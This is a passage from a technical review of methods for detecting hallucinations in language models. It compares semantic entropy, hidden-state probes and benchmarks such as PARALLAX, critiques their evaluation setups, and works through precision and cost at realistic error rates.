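The failure of semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition. When every sample agrees, the entropy is zero, so a self-consistent error can never score above a correct answer. At best it ties with the correct answers that are also unanimous, and AUROC counts a tie as half a win. If 90% of correct answers are unanimous, the AUROC is 0.45. (The few values above 0.5 presumably arise because the detector draws its own ten samples, which need not all agree.)

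The AUROC over all errors is an average of the AUROCs for self-consistent and inconsistent errors, weighted by how common each kind is. Semantic entropy averaged 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones, so its overall AUROC would be 0.80 if a fifth of a model's errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Semantic entropy can therefore get worse at detecting errors as models improve, because the share of self-consistent errors grows as inconsistent ones disappear.

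The probe results are more informative, since the definition of self-consistent errors does not guarantee that a probe will fail. The hidden states evidently contain some information about correctness even when the answers never vary. But that information is partly specific to the training questions. A probe trained on one question set and tested on the other scored only 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

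A second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore run a second model over the answer under teacher forcing, train a probe on its hidden states, and combine that probe's score with the score from the original model's probe. For Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ, adding Llama-3.1-70B raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879. But most of the gain seems to come from using a more capable model, since the Llama probe scored 0.874 by itself. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best weighting gave the original model's probe no weight.

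### Associated and unassociated hallucinations

Cheang and colleagues suggest why a model would repeat a mistake. Barack Obama's name often appears near the word "Chicago", so a model asked to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" may produce "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". They call this an *associated hallucination*, because it comes from a link the model learned between the person and the wrong answer. If the model has learned almost nothing about a person, it may still name a plausible city, but the name in the prompt has little influence on which one. They call this kind of error an *unassociated hallucination*.

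To separate the two, Cheang and colleagues took facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and put them into four templates such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". The other three ask for a mother, a spouse or a date of birth. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B each completed 12,293 prompts. For every wrong answer, the researchers ran the model again with attention to the person's name blocked, and measured how much the output probabilities changed. Their measure was the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the original probabilities $P$ and the new ones $Q$:

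$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\Vert\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are only two possible answers. If blocking the name lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is 0.10. If it lowers it only to 0.85, the divergence is 0.003. An error counts as associated if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers.

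| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Associated hallucinations make up 16% of LLaMA's errors and 14% of Mistral's, but these shares depend on the chosen threshold. The threshold also guarantees that associated hallucinations rely heavily on the person's name, so this similarity to correct answers is not a finding in itself, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge.

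Other measurements don't depend on the threshold in this way. In LLaMA, the hidden states at the name's tokens were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated ones in layers 10 to 15. Associated hallucinations were also more common for well-known people. They made up 1% of answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views and 14% of answers about those with the most, while unassociated hallucinations fell from 94% to 34%. Nearly a third of the errors about the most-viewed people therefore came from a learned link.

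The next table shows how well detectors distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The two probes are classifiers trained on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors. The consistency score, from the paper's appendix, compares five answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7.

| Detector | LLaMA: unassociated | LLaMA: associated | Mistral: unassociated | Mistral: associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
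| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Consistency of repeated answers | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

The consistency test used 200 answers of each kind, so the score for the associated errors has a standard error of about 0.03. The score of 0.62 is therefore better than guessing, but a detector this weak would miss many errors or raise many false alarms.

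Cheang and colleagues also trained LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. In one run, they paired 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. The model then refused 82% of new questions that had produced unassociated hallucinations. But it refused only 28% of those that had produced associated hallucinations, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had answered correctly. In a separate run, they trained the model to refuse questions that had produced associated hallucinations, and it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

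### Why fabrications cluster across questions

Unassociated hallucinations vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly, but across different questions their internal states cluster more tightly than those of correct answers or associated hallucinations. Their average cosine similarity is about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for each of the other two groups, whose states overlap almost completely.

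A simple model shows how shared wording can produce these numbers. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a vector $t$, which comes from the template and is the same for everyone, and a vector $s$, which is specific to the person. If the personal vectors all have the same length and are at right angles to $t$ and to one another, the cosine between the states for two people is

$$\frac{\lVert t\rVert^2}{\lVert t\rVert^2+\lVert s\rVert^2}.$$

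At a cosine of 0.5, the personal part is as long as the template part, and at 0.2 it is twice as long. In the early layers, where all three groups have cosines of about 0.9, it is only a third as long. This fits Cheang and colleagues' explanation, since information about the person reaches the last token only in the middle layers.

The same lack of knowledge lowers the spread of internal states across questions and raises the spread across repeated answers to one question. Before the model answers, its states for two little-known people are similar because they contain little information about either person. The output probabilities are spread over many possible names, so repeated answers about either person vary. A detector that treats all low spread as a sign of correctness would therefore accept these fabrications when comparing states across questions.

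The size of the gap depends on the prompts. States from the same template are more alike than states from different templates, such as one about someone's father and one about a date of birth. All pairs share a template in a group drawn from one template, but only a quarter do in a group split evenly over four. The published counts do not give the mix of templates in each group, so part of the difference between 0.5 and 0.2 could come from that mix. Questions that users phrase in their own words would share less wording, so the clustering might be weaker.

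### Korun's three types

Matic Korun, an independent researcher, sorts hallucinations into types by where their vectors lie relative to clusters of related vectors. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (Korun, 2026) tests the scheme with prompts designed to trigger each type.

| Type | Predicted position | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Drift to the centre | Near the overall centre, committed to no cluster | "The" |
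| Convergence on the wrong cluster | Well inside a cluster that does not fit the context | "The bank announced record levels of" |
| Coverage gap | Far from every cluster | "The xenoplasmic refractometry of late-Holocene" |

Convergence on the wrong cluster resembles an associated hallucination, while a coverage gap resembles an unassociated hallucination. Convergence on the wrong cluster is also close to the account in which a model hallucinates by falling into a wrong basin.

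Korun wrote 15 prompts of each type and had GPT-2-small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, continue each one for 60 tokens, in 20 runs. He measured the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before the first layer and the hidden states at the last layer. The fixed vectors separated the types more strongly than the hidden states did, although the scheme predicted that only the hidden states would separate them. Coverage-gap prompts produced tokens with longer fixed vectors than wrong-cluster prompts did, and the difference was significant in 18 runs. In the hidden states, coverage gaps had the shortest vectors in 19 runs, but the difference from either other type was significant in at most four. Neither the fixed vectors nor the hidden states distinguished drift from wrong-cluster convergence.

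In a follow-up, *Whitening Reveals Cluster Commitment as the Geometric Separator of Hallucination Types* (2026), Korun used 30 prompts per type and rescaled the hidden states so that ordinary text varied equally in every direction. The average similarity to the closest cluster then followed the predicted order, with 0.180 for wrong-cluster prompts, 0.172 for drift and 0.168 for coverage gaps. The differences are small, and after correction for multiple comparisons, wrong-cluster prompts differed significantly from coverage gaps in 8 of 20 runs and from drift in only 3.

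The follow-up also found that an entropy measure that separated the types in 90% of runs with the original 15 prompts per type did so in only 5% with 30 prompts per type. The repeated runs had varied only the random choices of tokens, so the 90% figure did not show that the result would hold for other prompts.

Nobody checked that the generated texts were hallucinations, and a continuation of "The" has no right answer to compare it with. The coverage-gap prompts also contain rare or invented words, which could change the vectors by themselves. Korun's results are therefore weak evidence about factual errors, and they provide little evidence about models thousands of times larger.

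### From low spread to truth

The argument that agreement between repeated answers indicates truth has three steps:

1. If repeated answers lie close together, the model strongly favours one answer.
2. If the model strongly favours one answer, it is recalling something it learned well.
3. If the model is recalling something it learned well, the answer is true.

The inference from agreement to a strong preference is the most secure, since it rests mostly on probability. It can still fail at very low temperatures, or when the vectors don't capture a difference in meaning, such as that between "Paris is the capital" and "Madrid is the capital".

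A strong preference is a less reliable sign of strong recall, particularly in models trained to act as assistants. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions before and after this training. They call an answer highly confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least 0.95. The models gave between 38 and 104 highly confident wrong answers before the training, and between 560 and 2,061 afterwards. Correct answers also became more confident, but not by as much, so the share of highly confident answers that were wrong rose from 3–4% to 11–26%.

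Some of the increase comes from the chat format of the prompts, but when Huang and colleagues removed it, the trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many highly confident errors as the originals. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because two comparisons in the paper give different counts for the trained version of Qwen3-8B (1,768 and 924).

These errors are also stable. When Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers at a temperature of 0.7, 68.4% of the highly confident errors recurred with the same false name. The errors don't seem to reflect strong recall, because they were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month, while associated hallucinations are most common for famous subjects. This difference may arise because Cheang and colleagues used models without assistant training. Assistant training seems to make a model give a single firm answer even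 when it has learned little about the subject.

Comparing the model's layers may not distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. In Mistral-7B, Huang and colleagues converted the hidden state at each layer into token probabilities. For highly confident answers, these probabilities changed across layers in much the same way whether the answer was right or wrong, and the token the model finally chose became the most likely one only in about the last 15% of layers.

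A model can also favour a wrong answer even when it has learned the right one. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then changed the wording around the question. Mistral-7B had placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but switched to the Pacific when the prompt told it to base its replies on facts. Such changes produced errors on 4% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Between 9% and 43% of those errors had high certainty, by measures including semantic entropy. Many correct answers had low certainty, even though the model had earlier answered the same questions correctly every time.

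The step from recall to truth fails because a model learns which words go together in its training text, and an association can be strong without answering the question. Chicago is connected with Obama, for example, but he wasn't born there. Popular misconceptions in the training text cause the same problem.

The counts from Cheang and colleagues give a rough idea of how often this happens. Their threshold is the average for correct answers, so many correct answers must fall below it. If about half do, roughly 1,750 of LLaMA's correct answers rely on the person's name strongly enough to pass, as do 1,406 wrong ones. Nearly half of the answers that pass this test of recall would then be wrong.

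### What defenders can still claim

The most defensible claim is that when a question has one correct answer, widely varying answers are a good sign that the model is guessing. The AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.84 for unassociated hallucinations support this. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy as a method that detects a subset of hallucinations called *confabulations*. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) defines these as arbitrary incorrect answers and notes that sampling misses errors a model makes consistently.

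Agreement is still evidence of truth, but how strong that evidence is depends on the model and the questions. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the trained version of Mistral-7B was right 42% of the time overall and 75% of the time when highly confident, so a quarter of its highly confident answers were still wrong.

Defenders can also argue that these failures mainly affect methods that compare repeated answers. Probes detected self-consistent errors fairly well from a single answer's hidden states, and Simhi and colleagues found that probes lost little accuracy on high-certainty errors, where certainty-based methods did much worse. But a probe learns from labelled examples which directions in the hidden states help identify errors, while a label-free score measures only how far apart the states lie. None of these studies tested the spread of tokens within an answer.

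The errors that Simhi and colleagues collected would make a good test of that spread. The conflict argument behind the D-Score depends on the model having information against its own answer, and the model had given the right answer six times for each of these questions. Adding a "truthful" direction to the hidden states corrected 13% to 21% of these errors on TriviaQA, compared with 5% to 7% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. If the D-Score cannot distinguish the high-certainty errors in this collection from correct answers of similar length, the conflict argument fails in the cases where it should be most likely to hold.

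## How the signal performs in controlled tests and in use

Most of the AUROCs so far come from papers that introduce a detector, and each paper used different models, questions and marking rules. Tests that run many detectors on the same data make comparison easier. The largest is *PARALLAX*, by Khizar Hussain and Murat Kantarcioglu of Virginia Tech, which covers 22 detection methods, 12 open models and six datasets. It applies all 22 methods only to Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eleven models, which have 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, it tests four methods on two datasets.

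### When wording reveals the label

Hussain and Kantarcioglu are mainly concerned that a detector can succeed on many datasets without detecting errors. In their setup, the prompts for four of the six datasets contain both a correct answer and a hallucinated one, so a detector may respond to differences in wording between the two. They call this setup teacher forcing, a term that more broadly means running a model over supplied text. The four datasets are HaluEval (general questions), MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA and a set of legal questions.

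A baseline that never runs a language model measures this effect. It counts the words in the hallucinated answer and in the reference answer, gives rare words more weight, and takes the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

However, this baseline uses the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. An answer copied from the reference matches it perfectly, so the 0.98 does not prove that the wording of a single answer reveals its label. A test of DRIFT, a classifier that Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce, is more convincing. DRIFT learns from the differences between an answer's hidden states at four upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval was 0.96 with the supplied answers but 0.62 when the language model wrote its own.

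The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. EigenScore appears in *PARALLAX* under the name of its paper, INSIDE.

| Detector | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Activation variance across samples | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Change between two layers (HalluShift) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
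| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| SAPLMA (trained probe) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| DRIFT (trained probe) | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The two datasets without answers in the prompt are RAGTruth and HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that label-free methods perform near chance on both, that trained probes work on HaluBench, and that no method scores above 0.57 on RAGTruth. The probes' results on HaluBench are the most consistent, since SAPLMA and DRIFT both averaged 0.88 across the twelve models.

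The label-free results on HaluBench are mixed. HaloScope, which measures how poorly a few stored directions reconstruct a new hidden state, scored 0.67. HalluShift, which measures the angle between an answer's states at 60% and 85% of the network's depth, scored 0.31. Reversing its direction would give 0.69, because the states of wrong answers changed less between those layers than the states of correct ones. This matches the assumption behind Ding and colleagues' drift score that faithful answers move more.

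Activation variance is the closest test of spread across repeated answers, but its results are difficult to interpret. The method measures how much each coordinate of the averaged hidden state varies over ten answers, then passes those variances to a classifier trained on labels. Its score of 0.78 on RAGTruth contradicts the claim that no method exceeds 0.57 there, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper attributes the score of 0.27 on TruthfulQA to popular myths, which the model repeats with little variation. That would explain a low score for a fixed rule that treats high variance as a warning sign, but a classifier trained on TruthfulQA labels should have learned the reverse pattern.

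A separate problem is that EigenScore may have had no spread to measure. According to an appendix, all generation used a temperature of zero, which makes a model give the same answer every time. A constant score gives an AUROC of exactly 0.50, which is EigenScore's value in four of the six columns. But the other sampling methods produced varied scores, so the appendix may be wrong. The paper is also inconsistent about DRIFT's AUROC on MedHallu, which is 0.55 in the main table and 0.890 in a table meant to verify the high scores.

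### Who wrote the answers

*PARALLAX* describes the RAGTruth and HaluBench answers as text the model generates freely, but the twelve tested models almost certainly did not write them. For *RAGTruth* (2024), human annotators marked six responses to each prompt. According to *LUMINA* (2025), these came from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, none of which is among the twelve. The human labels apply only to those responses, so testing a newer model on its own answers requires new labels. *LEMON* (2026) produced such labels for three newer models by using a fourth model as a judge, but *PARALLAX* describes no such step.

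In HaluBench, too, the tested models do not seem to have written the answers. *PARALLAX* lists exactly 250 passing and 250 failing answers, a split that twelve models writing freely would not all produce. Both datasets therefore seem to test how well a model's hidden states reveal errors in text from another source.

The RAGTruth failure may also be due more to the test than to the signal. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports hallucination rates on RAGTruth's question-answering part from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B. Based on its counts, a detector given only the name of the model that wrote each answer would have an AUROC of about 0.72. A trained probe could plausibly learn to tell some of these models apart by writing style, yet SAPLMA and DRIFT scored below 0.5. Noisy labels are an unlikely cause, because RAGTruth's two annotators agreed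 on 91.8% of responses.

A shortage of data is a more plausible explanation. Hussain and Kantarcioglu had 400 RAGTruth texts for training, while DRIFT uses 49,164 features. With only the remaining 100 texts for testing, a detector with no signal would often score anywhere from 0.43 to 0.57.

The whole comparison is also limited because Hussain and Kantarcioglu wrote their own versions of several detectors, and small implementation choices can ruin a method. For example, *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) examined LM-Polygraph's default version of asking a model whether its answer is true. The software reads the probability of the word "True" at a point where the model often writes something else. With Qwen3-4B, this gave AUROCs of 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA.

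The other limit is quantisation, storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. *PARALLAX* uses 4 bits per weight. For one combination of model and dataset, this produced invalid hidden states at four layers, and the researchers had to repeat the extraction with 8 bits. They do not report full-precision results, so quantisation's effect on the valid hidden states is unknown.

### Probes, EigenScore and class geometry on the same data

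*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compares detectors on three 4-bit models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each prompt contains a question and one supplied answer, either correct or wrong. The data are 400 items each from TruthfulQA, HaluEval, FEVER (claims that Wikipedia supports or refutes) and a synthetic set of simple facts. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the three models.

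| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FEVER | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.904–0.915 | 0.997–0.998 | 0.921–0.960 | 0.998–1.000 |
| EigenScore, last layer | 0.433–0.525 | 0.439–0.529 | 0.497–0.527 | 0.489–0.528 |
| Attention entropy, best of three layers | 0.489–0.603 | 0.866–0.941 | 0.580–0.686 | 0.639–0.774 |

EigenScore could not distinguish correct from wrong answers in this test because it samples ten new answers from the question and never uses the supplied one. The correct and wrong answers to a question therefore get the same score, apart from chance differences between samples, and the expected AUROC is 0.5. Aiersilan recognises this mismatch and does not count the result against sampling methods in general. The same mismatch may also explain some of EigenScore's scores in *PARALLAX*, where four datasets supply the answers.

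*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* turns the same point into a useful check, *within-question AUROC*, which compares correct and wrong answers only to the same question. A detector that gives the same score to every answer to a question always gets 0.5, even if it is good at finding the questions a model tends to get wrong. Reporting this alongside ordinary AUROC would show whether a detector identifies difficult questions or wrong answers.

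The probe results are probably too high. Aiersilan appears to have picked the best layer using test scores, and each test set has only 80 items. The synthetic set has 400 items but draws on only 156 statements, one true and one false for each of 78 facts, so it must contain repeats or close variants. These could fall in both the training and test data. On HaluEval, even attention entropy in the first layer reached 0.941 for Llama. Aiersilan attributes this to attention concentrating on supporting evidence when the answer is correct, but differences in length or wording between correct and incorrect answers could have the same effect.

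Aiersilan also measured how far apart the correct and wrong states are without training a classifier. The *separation ratio* is the distance between the average correct state and the average wrong state, divided by the average spread within each class. According to the main text, the ratio levels off in the layers where probes do best, but in an appendix it peaks at block 0 in six of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. Block 0 comes before the first layer, where a token's state contains no information about the rest of the text, so a high ratio there can only reflect which tokens the answers end with.

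The separation ratio averages the spread of both classes, so a high value would not show that wrong answers scatter more than correct ones. For example, if a probe's scores for correct and wrong answers form two bell curves with the same standard deviation, and their centres are 1.9 standard deviations apart, the probe has an AUROC of 0.91. The success of probes on HaluBench or TruthfulQA is therefore not evidence that correct answers are more coherent.

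### Hidden states against the model's own choice

A detector that reads hidden states is only worth the trouble if the model's output doesn't already provide the same information. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a large advantage for hidden states. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, subtracted the average state for the wrong options from the state for the correct one, and averaged the differences:

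$$d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\tilde h(Q_i,A_i)-\frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{w\in W_i}\tilde h(Q_i,w)\Big).$$

Here $A_i$ is the correct answer to question $Q_i$, $W_i$ is the set of wrong answers, and $\tilde h$ is the hidden state scaled to length one. For a new question, the method picks the option whose state has the largest inner product with $d$. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this raised the accuracy of five models from 35–48% to 45–80%.

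The comparison depended on how Armstrong and colleagues read the models' own choices. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two methods. *Cloze* scoring, which Armstrong and colleagues used, attaches each option to the question separately and compares the probabilities of the options' words, so the options never appear together in the model's input. *Lettered* scoring lists the options as A, B, C and takes the letter with the highest probability.

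The gain on science questions doesn't show that the hidden states contain information the model cannot express, because lettered scoring was not tested. Although lettered scoring lets the model compare the options and the hidden-state method scores each option alone, a claim that a model has information it doesn't express should be tested against the best available way to elicit that information.

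The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where a likely answer is often a popular misconception. A direction learned from 50 TruthfulQA questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81%. A direction learned from ARC-Challenge helped much less there, by 5 to 13 points in the three smallest models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in most models, which suggests that the method learned something specific to TruthfulQA.

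*Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) also found that error detectors generalise only between tasks that need similar skills. In *PARALLAX*, a DRIFT probe trained on TruthfulQA scored 0.586 on HaluBench, and one trained on RAGTruth scored 0.307.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried the ARC direction on text the model wrote itself. The model generated five answers to each TriviaQA question, and the researchers used the direction to pick one. Accuracy was 35.3%, slightly below the 36.0% of the model's default answer. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have given 46.7%.

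Two other studies measured what hidden states add to simpler signals. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, AUROC rose by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, it rose by only 0.002 and 0.004, because the output signals alone already scored near the maximum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes with classifiers that used only features of the prompt, such as the question's category. Hidden states improved predictions of correctness by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise.

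The value of hidden states depends on the task. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) asked models with 1 to 70 billion parameters for economic statistics. A linear model trained on hidden states and a few dozen known values often gave better estimates than the models' text output, especially for less common statistics. But estimating a number from related information is a different problem from deciding whether a finished answer is wrong.

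### Conflicting results on the same models

The studies agree that trained probes can distinguish supplied correct answers from supplied wrong ones on at least some datasets, but they disagree on how well. For Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a SAPLMA-style probe had an AUROC of 0.656 in *PARALLAX* and 0.914 in Aiersilan's study. Both tests used 4-bit weights and the last token's hidden state. The difference of 0.26 is much larger than most of the gains reported for new detectors. The gap is even larger on HaluEval, though the models differ. The AUROC was 0.54 for Llama-3.3-70B in *PARALLAX* and at least 0.997 for Aiersilan's three smaller models. Putting both answers in one prompt and choosing the layer based on test scores could each explain part of the difference, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell.

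The studies agree more closely about output probabilities. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found average token log-probability close to chance and conclude that detection must use internal states. Armstrong and colleagues found it weaker than their hidden-state direction, with an AUROC of 0.578 against 0.693 for single answers to ARC-Challenge questions. But it is a weak baseline, because the average probability of an answer's words depends on its phrasing as well as on whether it is true. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* found that adding hidden states to combined output signals improved detection by at most 0.060.

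### From a score to a decision

AUROC doesn't tell a user how many flagged answers are wrong. That depends on three numbers: the share of wrong answers the detector catches, $r$; the share of correct answers it flags, $f$; and the share of all answers that are wrong, $\pi$. The share of flagged answers that are wrong, called the *precision*, is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

In one of the tests by Raimondi and colleagues, the D-Score caught about 18% of hallucinations while flagging 5% of correct answers. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 are wrong. At those rates, the detector would flag 18 wrong answers and 45 correct ones, so about 29% of its flags would be right. The other 82 errors would make up 8.8% of the unflagged answers, only slightly lower than the original error rate of 10%.

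The next table shows how precision changes with the error rate, using the RAGTruth rates for GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B as the extremes. It also includes a hypothetical probe with an AUROC of 0.91. If its scores followed the two bell curves described above, this probe would catch about 60% of errors at the same false-alarm rate.

| Share of answers that are wrong | D-Score: flagged answers that are wrong | Probe: flagged answers that are wrong |
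|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 14% | 36% |
| 10% | 29% | 57% |
| 51.2% | 79% | 93% |

Test sets often contain far more errors than real use, which makes detectors look more precise than they would be in practice. Armstrong and colleagues report 85% precision at one cut-off, but three-quarters of the answers in that test were wrong. The detector caught 57% of the wrong answers and flagged 30% of the correct ones. At those same rates, its precision would be about 18% if only one answer in ten were wrong.

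Whether a flag is useful also depends on the costs of errors and checks. Checking an answer is worthwhile if its chance of being wrong, multiplied by the cost of an uncaught error, exceeds the cost of the check. With the D-Score and a 10% error rate, flagged answers are worth checking if an uncaught error costs more than 3.5 times as much as a check, and unflagged answers if it costs more than 11.4 times as much. The flag affects which answers are worth checking only between those two ratios, because below them no answers are worth checking and above them all are. For the hypothetical probe, the range is about 1.8 to 22.

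### Choosing the layer and the cut-off

A team that chooses the D-Score's layer, tolerance and cut-off on validation data needs separate data for a fair test. If the data contain several answers to each question, researchers should keep all answers to the same question on the same side of the split. Otherwise, as *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* points out, a trained detector is tested on questions it has already seen, which can inflate its score.

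Setting a 5% false-alarm rate accurately takes a large sample of correct answers. The usual method is to score the sample and place the cut-off so that 5% of the answers exceed it. With 100 correct answers, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 9%. With 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%. The D-Score is also a whole number, so many answers share the same value and there may be no cut-off that gives exactly 5%.

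People have to judge which answers in the sample are correct, and they sometimes get it wrong. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators were about 77% accurate after two rounds of training, and when two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If annotators mark wrong answers as correct, the cut-off can end up too high, so that the detector misses more errors. Trained probes also need labels for training, though in *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best TruthfulQA results with 250 labelled examples.

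The best layer varies too much to copy from another study. On HaluBench, a single-layer version of DRIFT scored 0.741 at 20% of the network's depth and 0.898 at 85%. Aiersilan's probes usually worked best near the middle of Llama and Mistral but at 68% to 89% of the depth of Qwen. Armstrong and colleagues found the best layers between 56% and 70% of the depth. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02, so a team that has tested its own model loses little by choosing the layer in advance.

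### Computing cost and access

Single-pass scores need little extra computation because the model computes hidden states anyway. In *PARALLAX*, extracting them took 9.6 milliseconds per prompt. SAPLMA's calculation added 111 milliseconds, and DRIFT's added 1.2 seconds. EigenScore and SelfCheckGPT each need ten extra answers, so they take much longer. EigenScore took about six hours per dataset of 500 items with a 70-billion-parameter model, or about 43 seconds per item. Hussain and Kantarcioglu put SelfCheckGPT at about ten minutes of processor time per prompt. Generating the extra answers in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

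Users of a commercial model can't read its hidden states, but they can pass its answers through an open model and measure that model's states. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues found that on standard tests, probes on another model's states predicted correctness about as well as probes on the model's own. They suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. The approach should work less well for errors that only the commercial model makes, or for questions too hard for the open model.

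### Larger and more capable models

The largest models in these tests have 70 to 72 billion parameters, and the strongest current models are closed. Within the tested range, model size has no consistent effect on DRIFT's performance. On HaluBench, DRIFT had an AUROC of 0.900 with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and 0.915 with Llama-3.3-70B. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC ranged from 0.590 with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to 0.808 with Qwen2.5-72B. With two models that DeepSeek trained to reason before answering, DRIFT's AUROC on HaluBench was 0.774 and 0.871. Both are below the twelve-model average, but two models are too few to show that reasoning makes detection harder.

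These figures are a poor basis for predicting results on much stronger models. The direction of a spread score can differ even between two Llama models, so a cut-off or layer chosen for a small model is little help in choosing one for a large model. The tests also mostly use short answers to factual questions, whereas people increasingly give the strongest models long, multi-step tasks. Companies could run the same tests on their own models, but outside researchers would need access to the hidden states to check the results.

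A lower error rate also increases the share of flags that are false alarms, even if detection stays equally good. If a stronger model makes mistakes in 1% of its answers, about 3.5% of the answers that the D-Score flags would be wrong, compared with about 11% of those that the hypothetical probe flags.
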